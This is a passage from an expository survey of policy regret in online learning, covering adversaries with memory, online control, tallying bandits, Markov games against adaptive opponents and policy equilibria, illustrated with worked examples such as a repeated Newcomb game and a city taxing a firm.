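Smaller steps reduce the effect of the adversary's memory but make the learner slower to reach a good point. The best step size is of order $1/\sqrt T$, and *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) gives the resulting bound as $D\sqrt{T(G^2+LG\,m(m+1))}$. With $D=G=L=1$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,730 for a memory of 1 and 7,550 for a memory of 7. With a memory of 1, the learner moves by at most about 0.0006 per round.

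A learner with separate actions can't do this. It can change its probabilities slightly between rounds, but the adversary reacts to the action the learner draws, and that action is either the same as before or completely different.

A change to the Newcomb game shows what the small steps achieve. Suppose the player chooses a probability $q_t$ of one-boxing, and the predictor sees the probabilities themselves and puts $1{,}000{,}000\,q_{t-1}$ dollars in the second box. The player's expected payoff in dollars is

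$$1{,}000{,}000\,q_{t-1}+1{,}000\,(1-q_t).$$

With last round's probability held fixed, raising $q_t$ always lowers the payoff, so an algorithm that optimizes only the current round's payoff moves towards two-boxing. Always using the same $q$ would earn $1{,}000+999{,}000\,q$, and an algorithm that follows the slope of this function moves towards one-boxing. To calculate that slope, the player needs to know how the predictor uses the previous choice. The $\sqrt T$ rate therefore depends on the stronger feedback as well as on convexity. With bandit feedback, the earlier table gave a worse rate of $T^{4/5}$ for convex losses.

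Anava and colleagues also show that regret grows only like $\log T$ if the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. For convex losses that can change abruptly, they give a randomised algorithm that rarely switches and has regret again of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

Small steps also limit switching costs that depend on how far the learner moves, such as a fee proportional to the value traded. With steps of order $1/\sqrt T$, the learner moves a total distance of at most order $\sqrt T$. Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis (2022), in *Optimal Comparator Adaptive Online Learning with Switching Cost*, note that gradient descent can handle a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of distance by scaling its steps, which gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\lambda T}$. Movement costs are harder to handle for algorithms built to search an unlimited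 region quickly, because their steps can grow exponentially, but Zhang and colleagues obtain the same dependence on $\lambda$ and $T$ for one such algorithm.

### Memories that fade or vary

The adversary's memory need not end after $m$ rounds, as long as old choices matter less and less. Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg (2022), in *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory*, measure the total influence of past choices by a number $H$. If a choice made $k$ rounds ago has weight $\rho^k$, then in the simplest version

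$$H=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k\rho^k=\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)^2}.$$

Each weight is multiplied by $k$ because a slow-moving learner may have moved up to $k$ steps over the last $k$ rounds. Kumar and colleagues prove that policy regret of order $\sqrt{HT}$ is possible, and that no learner can do better in the worst case.

The guarantee for mini-batching does not cover De Farias and Megiddo's opponent, who gives each of the learner's past choices a tenth less weight than the one after it. If the learner's choices are points in a convex region and the losses are convex, a memory that fades at this rate has $H=90$, and policy regret can still grow like $\sqrt T$. But the learner must know how the memory fades and see the whole loss function after each round. Kumar and colleagues leave bandit feedback and unknown dynamics to future work.

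*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) extends these methods by allowing the memory length to change from round to round. It treats the memory as a penalty for movement, which is larger when more later losses depend on the points from before the move. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) uses a similar reduction to bound regret on every interval of rounds, not just over the whole game. This bound holds if the learner knows all the memory lengths in advance.

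*Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (2026) treats memory as delayed feedback instead. A choice affects the current loss and up to $m$ later ones, so the learner waits for all of these losses before crediting the choice with its part in each. Any guarantee for feedback delayed by at most $m$ rounds then carries over to losses with memory. Assigning credit this way avoids the mistake EXP3 makes in the repeated Newcomb game.

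Constraints make the problem harder. A firm setting prices, for example, might have to stay within a limit that varies unpredictably. For losses with memory, *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Memory and Predictions* (2026) bounds regret by order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for a fixed $m$, but the total amount by which the learner breaks the constraints may grow like $T^{3/4}$.

### Online control

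In online control, the learner runs a physical system, such as a heater or a wind turbine, whose state depends on everything the learner has done before. In each round, the learner chooses a controller, which is a rule for turning observations into actions. Regret compares the learner's total loss with the total loss the best fixed controller would have had, given the states that controller would itself have produced. This is therefore policy regret, with the physical system taking the place of the adversary's memory.

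Suppose the learner is heating a room. Let $s_t$ be the difference between the room's temperature and the target, $u_t$ the effect of the heater and $w_t$ the effect of the weather, all in degrees. If half of any difference remains an hour later, then

$$s_{t+1}=0.5\,s_t+u_t+w_t.$$

If the room is 2 degrees above the target and the heater adds 1, the dynamics imply that the room would still be 2 degrees above the target an hour later without the weather. If it is 3 degrees above, the weather must have added 1. Because the weather doesn't depend on the heater, the learner can use this effect to calculate what the temperature would have been under any other controller. Knowing the dynamics therefore gives the learner the same kind of information that Anava and colleagues assume about what would have happened under other choices.

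A remaining difficulty is that the costs may not be convex. If the controller sets $u_t=-Ks_t$, the temperature after several hours depends on powers of $K$, and the cost can rise and fall several times as $K$ changes. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by letting the controller respond to past disturbances instead, for example with

$$u_t=M_1w_{t-1}+M_2w_{t-2}+\dots+M_Hw_{t-H}.$$

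Here $H$ is the number of past disturbances the controller uses. The temperature is then a linear function of $M_1,\dots,M_H$, so a convex cost of temperature and heating is also convex in them. In this room, less than a thousandth of the heater's effect remains after ten hours, so the system's memory is effectively short. The learner can therefore change the controller in small steps and keep its policy regret to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. Kumar and colleagues simplify the analysis and improve the bound.

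In earlier analyses, the bound could depend on $H$, the number of past disturbances the controller uses. For the control of storage systems, *Optimal Regret for Online Storage Control via Cumulative Policies* (2026) proves a $\sqrt T$ bound that does not depend on $H$. Like the analysis of gradient descent, its proof separates the regret of choosing controllers as if each had always been running from the extra loss caused by changing them.

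### Competing with every sequence of actions

Complete policy regret compares the learner with the best of all possible action sequences, and keeping it low can be impractical even when the adversary's memory is bounded. Suppose every loss is 1 unless the learner's last 20 actions match a secret sequence. With two actions there are more than a million possible sequences, and a learner with bandit feedback can do little more than try them in turn.

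In *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits*, Malik, Li and Singh assume that the order of past actions does not matter. In a tallying bandit, the average loss of an action depends only on how many times the learner has played it in the last $m$ rounds, including the current one. For example, a listener might enjoy a song the first time it plays in an hour but be tired of it by the fourth. With two actions and $m=20$, the learner has to estimate at most 40 average losses instead of searching more than a million action sequences. Their algorithm's complete policy regret is of order $mk\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no learner can do better than about $\sqrt{mkT}$.

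The game that punishes repetition is a tallying bandit with $m=2$. An action's loss is 0 if the learner has played it once in the last two rounds and 1 if the learner has played it twice. To have low complete policy regret, a learner must switch actions in nearly every round, which mini-batching does not do.

After its first round, the repeated Newcomb game is also a tallying bandit with $m=2$. The payoffs in dollars are:

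| | Played once in the last two rounds | Played twice |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

A learner can find out all four numbers in a few rounds. The best sequence is still to one-box until the last round and then two-box, so low complete policy regret requires one-boxing in nearly every round.

Unlike mini-batching, the algorithm for tallying bandits needs the average losses to stay the same throughout the game. If a new predictor took over halfway through and rewarded two-boxing instead, the four payoffs would change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

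## What if the opponent responds to the learner's whole policy?

The adversaries considered so far respond to actions the learner has taken, but some opponents respond to the policy that determines those actions. For example, when a government publishes a tax code, people can move away because of what it would charge them in future. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to such opponents.

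### Policies and responses

Their setting is the Markov game, which is played in episodes of $H$ steps. At every step the game is in one of $S$ states. The learner picks one of $A$ actions while the opponent picks one of $B$. The state and the two actions determine the learner's reward, between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of the next state.

A policy gives the probability of each action for every state and step. The learner runs one policy, called the deployed policy, for a whole episode and may choose a different one for the next. Episodes now take the place of rounds, so $T$ counts episodes.

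In episode $t$, the opponent plays the policy $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$, where $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t$ are the learner's policies in episodes 1 through $t$ and $f_t$ is the opponent's response function. Because $f_t$ takes the current policy $\pi^t$ as an input, the learner in effect announces its policy and the opponent replies before the episode starts. The opponent knows the probabilities in the policy but not how the learner's random draws will turn out.

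Let $V(\pi,\mu)$ be the learner's expected total reward in an episode if it plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\mu$. Policy regret is then

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V\big(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)\big)-V\big(\pi^t,f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)\big)\Big).$$

Each policy is paired with the response it would draw. External regret would instead pair $\pi$ with the actual response, $f_t(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^t)$.

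Memory is also defined differently here, since an opponent with a memory of $m$ responds to the last $m$ policies, including the current one. A memory of 1 therefore means reacting to the current policy alone, whereas in the earlier games it meant remembering one previous action. If we treat each policy as a single action in a bandit problem, an opponent with a memory of $m\ge 1$ in the Markov game becomes a bandit adversary with a memory of $m-1$, so an opponent who reacts only to the current policy is oblivious.

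Against such an opponent, an ordinary bandit algorithm has policy regret of order $H\sqrt{T|\Pi|}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. This number is usually very large, because there are $A^{HS}$ deterministic policies. Even a game with 2 actions, 4 states and 5 steps has $2^{20}$, or more than a million.

### The value of committing first

Suppose the opponent has a memory of 1 and uses the same response function $f$ in every episode. The best fixed policy then earns $\max_\pi V(\pi,f(\pi))$ per episode. If the opponent also responds in its own best interest, this benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by committing to a policy that such an opponent sees before responding.

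An invented one-step game shows the effect. A city sets a low or high tax on a firm, which can stay or leave. The city's rewards are:

| | Firm stays | Firm leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High tax | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The high tax raises more money whether the firm stays or leaves, but the firm stays under the low tax and leaves under the high one. The city therefore gets 0.4 per episode if it commits to the low tax and 0.2 if it commits to the high one. Over 1,000 episodes, a city that always sets the high tax has no external regret but a policy regret of 200.

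The city may do even better by randomising. Suppose it announces the probability of a high tax, and the firm stays if that probability is at most 1/4. By announcing exactly 1/4, the city earns an average of $0.75\times0.4+0.25\times0.9=0.525$. This works only because the firm responds to the announced probability, not to the rate the city then draws.

The opponent may also be hostile, always choosing the response that leaves the learner with the least reward. The benchmark is then the value of the corresponding zero-sum game. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that known algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ against this benchmark.

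### What makes learning hard

As in the bandit setting, an opponent who never forgets the learner's first policy can force linear policy regret. Some limit on the opponent's memory is therefore necessary, but in Markov games it is not sufficient.

One difficulty is an opponent whose responses change over time. Kwon and colleagues had studied a learner that faces one of $L$ environments in each episode, drawn at random, without finding out which. They constructed cases in which finding a good policy takes exponentially many episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora turn these cases into Markov games by giving the opponent $L$ policies, each of which makes the game behave like one of the environments. If the opponent picks among them at random, the learner's expected regret is at least of order

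$$\sqrt{T\,(SA/L)^L},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions in the original environments. At least one fixed sequence of opponent policies must be as bad as this average, so the opponent does not need to randomise.

With $S=L=20$ and $A=2$, the factor $(SA/L)^L$ is about a million, so the learner needs about a million times as many episodes to reach a given average regret as it would without that factor. This opponent ignores the learner, so policy regret equals external regret, and the difficulty can't come from the opponent reacting. The learner struggles because the opponent's policy may differ between episodes, so it can't safely combine what it sees in them.

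Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also require the opponent to be stationary, meaning its response function stays the same throughout the game. But a stationary opponent can still hide a good response among a huge number of bad ones. In their construction, the states follow a fixed order whatever the players do, and the learner gets a reward of 1 only if the opponent plays a particular action at the last step. The opponent plays that action only in response to one secret policy.

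Each failed attempt rules out one policy and gives no information about the rest. The learner has to try them one by one, so its policy regret is at least of order $\min\{T,|\Pi|\}$. In the game with $2^{20}$ policies, it would need about half a million episodes on average to find the right one.

Seeing the opponent's full policy after each episode would help with external regret but does not help with policy regret, because that requires knowing how the opponent would have responded to policies the learner has not tried.

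### Opponents who respond consistently

The learner can make progress if the response to one policy carries information about the response to others. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if it responds in the same way wherever two policies make the same choice. For an opponent with a memory of 1, the condition is

$$\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\nu_h(\cdot\mid s)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\pi)_h(\cdot\mid s)=f(\nu)_h(\cdot\mid s)$$

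for every state $s$, step $h$ and pair of policies $\pi$ and $\nu$. With a longer memory, the two sequences of remembered policies must match at that state and step. The opponent with a secret policy violates this condition, because changing the learner's choice at step 1 can change the opponent's response at the last step.

If the learner uses only deterministic policies, a consistent opponent with a memory of 1 has at most one response for each combination of step, state and learner action. That makes at most $HSA$ responses, or 40 in the game with more than a million policies. The learner can estimate each one from any episode in which it took that action in that state at that step.

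Their algorithm for this case, OPO-OMLE, uses optimism. It keeps a range of plausible values for the game's transition probabilities and for each of the opponent's responses. Before each episode, it calculates what every policy would earn under the most favourable plausible values and uses the policy with the highest result. If that policy does as well as predicted, the learner has little regret; if it does worse, the new data narrow the range and lower the estimate.

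For long games, the policy regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SABT\log|\Pi|}$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of policies now appears only inside a logarithm. With 2 actions for each player, 4 states and 5 steps, the formula gives about $370\sqrt T$, compared with about $5{,}100\sqrt T$ for the bandit method, ignoring constants and other logarithms in both. (The paper's own simplification has a factor of $SA^2$ under the square root where substituting $|\Pi|=A^{HS}$ gives $S^2A$.)

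If the opponent has a longer memory, the learner must also avoid changing policies too often. A second algorithm, APE-OVE, tests policies in a small number of long epochs and drops those that look clearly worse than the best. Like mini-batching with a known $m$, it ignores the first $m-1$ episodes after each change of policy.

The policy regret is again of order $\sqrt T$. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ lower bound for bandits with memory, because a repeated policy's expected reward does not drift when the opponent is stationary.

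This second guarantee can be weak if some states are hard to reach. The bound grows like $\sqrt{T/d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches a given state and takes a given action at a given step. If one policy reaches a state in only one episode in 10,000, the bound is 100 times larger than with $d^*=1$. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some dependence on $d^*$ is unavoidable but have no proof. Both algorithms need few episodes, but they take a great deal of computation because they have to search through all the policies.

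Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that consistency is natural for a self-interested opponent, because responding arbitrarily would not increase its reward. That is true if the opponent's actions affect only its immediate reward, but an opponent that plans ahead may respond to choices the learner will make later. Suppose the city announces tax rates for two years, and the firm decides in the first year whether to build a factory. Two tax plans with the same first-year rate can lead to different decisions if their second-year rates differ. The firm is then inconsistent even though it acts in its own best interest. The Stackelberg value remains the right benchmark for the city in this game, but the guarantees for consistent opponents do not show that the city can learn to achieve it.

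Counting states and actions is also impractical in very large games. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) obtains the $\sqrt T$ rate for a broader class of games by limiting the Eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a model that fits all the earlier data can still be badly wrong about something new. If this number is small, a learner can predict the results of many policies after trying only a few.

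### When the players cannot see the state

Players often see only signals of the true state, and each may see different ones. A trader, for example, does not see other traders' information. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies this case. Policies may depend on everything a player has observed and done during the episode, so the opponent usually doesn't know exactly what the learner will do next.

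Arora assumes that the opponent is posterior-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in how the learner's behaviour looks to the opponent causes only a small change in the response. Let $\tau$ be what the opponent has observed and done so far, and $g_h(\pi,\tau)$ its action probabilities at step $h$ in response to policy $\pi$. Let $S_h(\pi,\tau)$ be the learner's action probabilities at that step, averaged over what the learner may have seen given $\tau$. With a memory of 1, the condition is that some finite number $L$ satisfies

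$$\big\|g_h(\pi,\tau)-g_h(\nu,\tau)\big\|_1\le L\,\big\|S_h(\pi,\tau)-S_h(\nu,\tau)\big\|_1$$

for all policies, steps and histories. The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means adding up the absolute differences between probabilities. For a longer memory, the right-hand side uses the largest difference among the $m$ remembered pairs of policies.

The average in $S_h$ depends on how the opponent has acted, so Arora calculates it as if the opponent had followed a fixed reference policy, such as choosing at random. Otherwise the opponent's response would affect the distance used to judge whether that response is smooth. Arora criticises parallel work by Sang and Nguyen-Tang for this circularity, but credits them with showing why some condition of this type is necessary. They constructed a stationary opponent with bounded memory against whom sublinear policy regret is impossible without such a condition,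 even though the learner's observations are informative.

One of Arora's examples is an opponent who responds optimally to a smoothed estimate of the learner's policy. Exact best responses can fail the condition because they may change abruptly. The firm that stays if the chance of a high tax is at most 1/4 leaves when the city raises the chance slightly above that. Both sides of the inequality also refer to the same step, so the firm that builds a factory because of next year's tax rate fails the condition too.

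### Keeping a policy until the data refute it

Arora's algorithm also relies on optimism and assumes that a short run of the learner's observations is enough to tell different models of the game apart. At the start of each epoch, the learner collects all the models that fit its past data reasonably well, where a model describes both the game and the opponent's responses. It picks the combination of policy and model with the highest predicted reward. It then deploys the policy, ignores the first $m-1$ episodes, and records up to $2^e$ more in epoch $e$.

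After each recorded episode, the learner compares how well the chosen model and the best-fitting model explain the data. If the chosen model does much worse, the learner ends the epoch at once and picks again.

Arora shows how a learner without this test can miss the best action entirely. In an example with a million episodes and 21 actions, one action has an average reward of 3/4 and the others 1/2. The learner knows only that each average lies between 1/8 and 7/8. Since an untried action might average 7/8, an optimistic learner may prefer untried actions and, if it breaks ties badly, leave the best one until last. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so the game ends before the learner reaches that action. On average, it earns 1/4 less per episode than the best action would, or 250,000 less in total. With the test, it abandons a bad action as soon as the data clearly show that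 the action's average reward is below 7/8.

The resulting policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_E$ is a version of the Eluder dimension, and $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how much the candidate models can vary and also grows with $m$. The second term covers the episodes the learner ignores after scheduled changes of policy. The rate also holds if the opponent's memory fades geometrically, provided that the learner waits longer after each change. If each policy has a tenth less weight than the next, the wait is about 145 episodes in a game of a million.

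To prove a matching lower bound, Arora embeds an ordinary bandit problem in a two-step game. The learner's first action leads to one of $d$ states, and one of these gives a slightly higher reward than the others. The opponent has only one action, so it can't react. Any learner still has expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{dT}$, and $d_E$ is proportional to $d$ in this game.

The upper and lower bounds therefore agree on the $\sqrt T$ rate, but they differ in how they grow with the number of actions. In this family of games $\bar\beta_T$ also grows like $d$, so the upper bound grows like $d$ while the lower bound grows like $\sqrt d$. In Arora's simulations, regret grew roughly like $d^{0.78}$, between the two. The lower bound also doesn't show the effect of memory.

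Another simulation had the learner choose among six fixed rules for classifying handwritten digits. The opponent looked at the last four rules and showed more of the digits that those rules tended to get wrong. Over 16,384 episodes, the policy regret was:

| Method | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Epochs with the test | 207 |
| Epochs without the test | 1,844 |
| Best rule so far, with a random rule 10% of the time | 987 |
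| Random rule every time | 4,097 |

The first two methods differ only in the test, so the gap between them is good evidence that the test matters. The comparison with the other two depends heavily on a penalty of 0.15 that Arora adds whenever the last four rules are not all the same. A learner that picks at random incurs this penalty in almost every episode, for a total of about 2,450. If the method in the third row has settled on a favourite rule, it incurs the penalty in about 29 per cent of episodes, which accounts for about 720 of its 987.

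### Two predictors

This invented example uses Newcomb's problem as a simple test of the smoothness condition. In each episode the player chooses a probability $q$ of one-boxing. The predictor knows only $q$, not how the random draw will turn out, so $S_h$ is the pair of probabilities $q$ and $1-q$.

The first predictor fills the second box with probability $q$. If the player changes $q$ from 0.6 to 0.7, the predictor's probabilities change by the same amount as the player's, so the condition holds with $L=1$. The player's expected payoff in dollars is again $1{,}000+999{,}000\,q$.

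The second predictor fills the box only if $q$ is at least 0.9. Lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.899 changes the player's probabilities by a total of 0.002 and the predictor's by 2, so $L$ would have to be at least 1,000. Two values of $q$ closer together on either side of the threshold would require a larger $L$, so no finite $L$ is enough. The expected payoff falls from \$1,000,100 at $q=0.9$ to \$101 at $q=0.899$. Nozick's being, who leaves the box empty if the player lets a random event decide, is the extreme case, with a threshold of 1.

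If the player may use only $q=0$ and $q=1$, both predictors satisfy the condition with $L=1$, because these two policies are as far apart as possible and the responses can't differ by more than the policies do. A threshold predictor can violate the condition only when the player can randomise.

Even then, the player may lose little. A player who knows that there is a single threshold can find it by trying $q=0.5$, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on whether the box was full, and so on. Twenty attempts locate it to within a millionth and cost at most about \$20 million, in a game where constant one-boxing earns \$1,000 billion over a million episodes. But if the predictor fills the box only when $q$ lies in a secret interval of width 0.0001, the player learns almost nothing from an empty box about where to look next, and the search may take thousands of episodes. The smoothness condition excludes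 both predictors, although only the second is hard to learn. Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave open what weaker condition would separate the opponents a learner can handle from those it can't.

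## What happens when several players minimise policy regret against one another?

An adversary designed only to reward and punish particular sequences of actions can make low external regret and low policy regret incompatible, but most opponents have their own payoffs and may be learning too. Arora and colleagues (2018) show that the two goals are compatible in two-player games if both players use common learning algorithms such as Hedge or EXP3. However, players who use these algorithms hardly react to each other's recent moves, and cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on such reactions.

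### Opponents that barely react

Hedge and EXP3 change their probabilities in small steps, so the other player's last few actions make little difference to what they do next. Arora and colleagues call this property stability. Let $p_t$ be an algorithm's probabilities in round $t$, and let $\tilde p_t$ be what they would have been if the other player's last $m$ actions had been different. The algorithm is stable if

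$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t-\tilde p_t\|\right]\le S(T)$$

for some $S(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. For Hedge and EXP3, $S(T)$ is of order $m\sqrt T$. In a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, changing the other player's last ten actions shifts Hedge's probabilities by at most 5 percentage points.

Against a stable opponent, a player with low external regret also has low policy regret. If the opponent's actual play stayed the same, switching to a fixed action would gain the player at most its external regret, $R(T)$. The opponent would in fact have played slightly differently, but stability limits how much this can change the total. The policy regret is therefore at most

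$$\|P\|\,S(T)+R(T),$$

where $S(T)$ describes the opponent's algorithm and $\|P\|$ measures the size of the player's payoffs. If both players use Hedge or EXP3, both kinds of regret are of order $\sqrt T$ for any fixed $m$.

This theorem is weaker than it looks, because its version of policy regret replaces only the player's last $m$ actions. A Hedge opponent reacts little when the player changes its actions in a few rounds, but a great deal when the player changes them throughout the game. In the example of the city that sets a low or high tax on a firm, suppose both players use Hedge. The firm earns 1 if it stays under the low tax, 0 if it stays under the high tax, and 0.5 if it leaves. The city earns more from the high tax whatever the firm does, so it learns to set the high tax. The firm then learns to leave, and the city ends up with 0.2 a round.

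If the city had set the low tax for only the last ten rounds, the firm would still have left, so the theorem's version of policy regret is low. But if it had set the low tax from the start, the firm would have learned to stay, and the city would have earned nearly 0.4 a round. Under the original definition, which replaces the whole history, the city's policy regret grows by about 0.2 a round.

### Policy equilibrium

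When both players have low external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over pairs of actions. Imagine a mediator who draws a pair $(a,b)$ from $\sigma$ and tells each player which action to take. In equilibrium, neither player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and play some fixed action $a'$. If $\sigma(a,b)$ is the probability of the pair and $u_1$ is player 1's payoff, the condition for player 1 is

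$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a',b).$$

Player 2's action $b$ comes from the same distribution on both sides, so the condition assumes that player 2 would not react to the change.

Arora and colleagues define policy equilibrium to include that reaction. In the simplest version, each player remembers one round. A function $f$ gives player 1's next action in response to player 2's last one, and a function $g$ does the same for player 2. The equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over pairs of such functions. Drawing a new pair each round and applying it to the last actions produces a sequence of play, and $\sigma$ is now a long-run distribution of the action pairs in that sequence. If there is more than one such distribution, only one has to satisfy the condition

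$$\sum_{a,b}\sigma(a,b)\,u_1(a,b)\ \ge\ \sum_{f,g}\pi(f,g)\,u_1(a',g(a'))$$

for every fixed action $a'$, along with the matching condition for player 2. The right-hand side is what player 1 would earn by always playing $a'$ while player 2 responded to it. Arora and colleagues prove that if both players have sublinear policy regret, their average play approaches the set of outcomes that policy equilibria can produce.

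Every coarse correlated equilibrium is also the outcome of some policy equilibrium. Suppose the mediator draws $(a,b)$ from $\sigma$ as before, and $f$ and $g$ are constant functions with values $a$ and $b$. Then $g(a')$ is $b$, and the policy condition reduces to the ordinary one. Arora and colleagues give a longer proof, in which they construct stable algorithms whose play converges to $\sigma$.

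The reverse does not hold, as one of their examples shows. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Column plays $c$ | Column plays $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays $a$ | 3/4 | 0 |
| Row plays $b$ | 1 | 0 |

The column player gets 1 whatever happens. Suppose it plays $c$ after the row player plays $a$, and $d$ after $b$. The row player earns 3/4 a round by always playing $a$, and would earn nothing by always playing $b$ once the column player had responded. Repeated play of $(a, c)$ is therefore a policy equilibrium. It is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, because $b$ would earn 1 a round if the column player kept playing $c$, so the row player's external regret over 1,000 rounds is 250.

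The larger set of equilibria is not necessarily better. In this game the players could settle on $b$ and $c$, which is a coarse correlated equilibrium and pays the row player 1 instead of 3/4. The column player also has no incentive of its own to punish $b$. Arora and colleagues leave open how bad policy equilibria can be for the players as a group, and how to define the reaction to a change when there are three or more players.

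### Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Reciprocity serves both players' interests in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Liu and colleagues use these payoffs for each player:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0.2 |

Defection always gives a higher payoff in the current round, so mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Two players who minimise external regret therefore end up with about 0.2 each per round. Two Tit-for-Tat players cooperate throughout and get 0.6 each.

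Mutual Tit-for-Tat is a policy equilibrium, because a player who always defected would get only 0.2 once the other had responded. Constant defection by both players is also a policy equilibrium, because a player who always cooperated instead would get nothing. Low policy regret therefore allows cooperation but does not ensure it.

Liu and colleagues criticise the 2018 results for leaving out reciprocity. Stability excludes Tit-for-Tat opponents, whose next move depends entirely on the player's last one. The comparators are also constant actions, so they cannot represent a rule such as "copy the opponent's last move". Liu and colleagues' alternative, Repeated Policy Regret or RP-Regret, uses strategies instead of actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history of both players' moves. Let $\pi_{1:T}$ be the learner's strategies in rounds 1 to $T$, $\mu_{1:T}$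 the opponents' strategies, and $J_T$ the learner's total expected loss. RP-Regret is

$$J_T(\pi_{1:T},\mu_{1:T})-\min_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in\mathcal C}J_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\mu_{1:T}),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of comparators. A comparator may react to the opponents and may also change its strategy during the game.

A change to the learner's play changes the history, and the opponents' strategies respond to the new history, but the strategies $\mu_{1:T}$ themselves stay the same. If an opponent switches from Tit-for-Tat to constant defection after 500 rounds, every comparator faces that switch at the same time, even if the opponent would not have switched against a more cooperative player.

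Two Tit-for-Tat players each have external regret of 0.4 a round, or 400 over 1,000 rounds, because defecting against a player who kept cooperating would score 1 instead of 0.6. Their RP-Regret is at most 0.4 each for the whole game. A player who defects gains 0.4 immediately but loses 0.6 in the next round if they return to cooperation, or 0.4 if they defect again. Defecting increases a player's total only in the last round, when the other player can no longer respond.

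### How much the players may remember

No learner can guarantee sublinear RP-Regret without limits on both the comparators and the opponents. Liu and colleagues first consider a game where the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. An opponent who knows the learner's algorithm can always show the side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. A comparator that could change freely would guess correctly in every round, and the learner's regret would be at least $T/2$. The comparator's total change in strategy must therefore be sublinear.

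Even a comparator that never changes its strategy can guess right in every round if it remembers the whole history. The length of the history identifies the current round, so a fixed strategy can specify the right guess for each one. Liu and colleagues therefore also restrict the comparator's memory.

The opponents need a similar restriction, and limiting them to one round of memory is not enough. Liu and colleagues show this using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The opponent has two extra moves, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and plays as follows.

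1. In round 1, it plays $M_2$ if the learner is at least as likely to cooperate as to defect, and $M_1$ otherwise.
2. In round 2, it copies the learner's first move if it played $M_1$, and does the opposite if it played $M_2$.
3. From round 3 onwards, it repeats its own previous move.

The opponent therefore settles on defection with probability at least 1/2, and the learner earns at most 2.5 a round on average from round 2. A player who always cooperated after $M_1$, or always defected after $M_2$, would have made the opponent cooperate permanently and earned at least 3 a round, so the regret grows by at least 0.5 a round. The opponent looks back at most one round, but its own previous move reflects what happened at the start. The opponent who never cooperates again after a single defection carries information forward in the same way.

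Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, had already noted that an adversary with a sliding window of memory can use its own actions to remind itself of older events. Their example is a hospital that audits how a series of temporary employees use patient records. Each employee reacts to recent audits but then leaves, and the replacement has no memory of them. A $k$-adaptive adversary likewise forgets everything after each window of $k+1$ rounds.

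Their $k$-adaptive regret lets the adversary react to the comparator within each window, but each new window begins from the real history. With $k=0$ this is external regret, and letting $k$ grow without limit gives a fully adaptive adversary. Suppose that a learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 1 always cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat opponent. A comparator that always defects gets 1 in the first round of each window and 0.2 in the others:

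| $k$ | Cooperation, total per window | Defection, total per window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A window of three rounds is therefore long enough for cooperation to give the higher payoff. Blocki and colleagues also let payoffs depend on recent outcomes, since a hospital may lose more from a violation that follows several others. If the players see only these outcomes and not each other's actions, no efficient algorithm can minimise even the $k=0$ version unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

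Liu and colleagues object that ordinary repeated games do not restart in this way. They instead require the effect of old events to fade exponentially. If two histories end with the same $L$ rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them only by a factor between $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ and $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. The proofs show that some limit on recall is necessary, though not this one.

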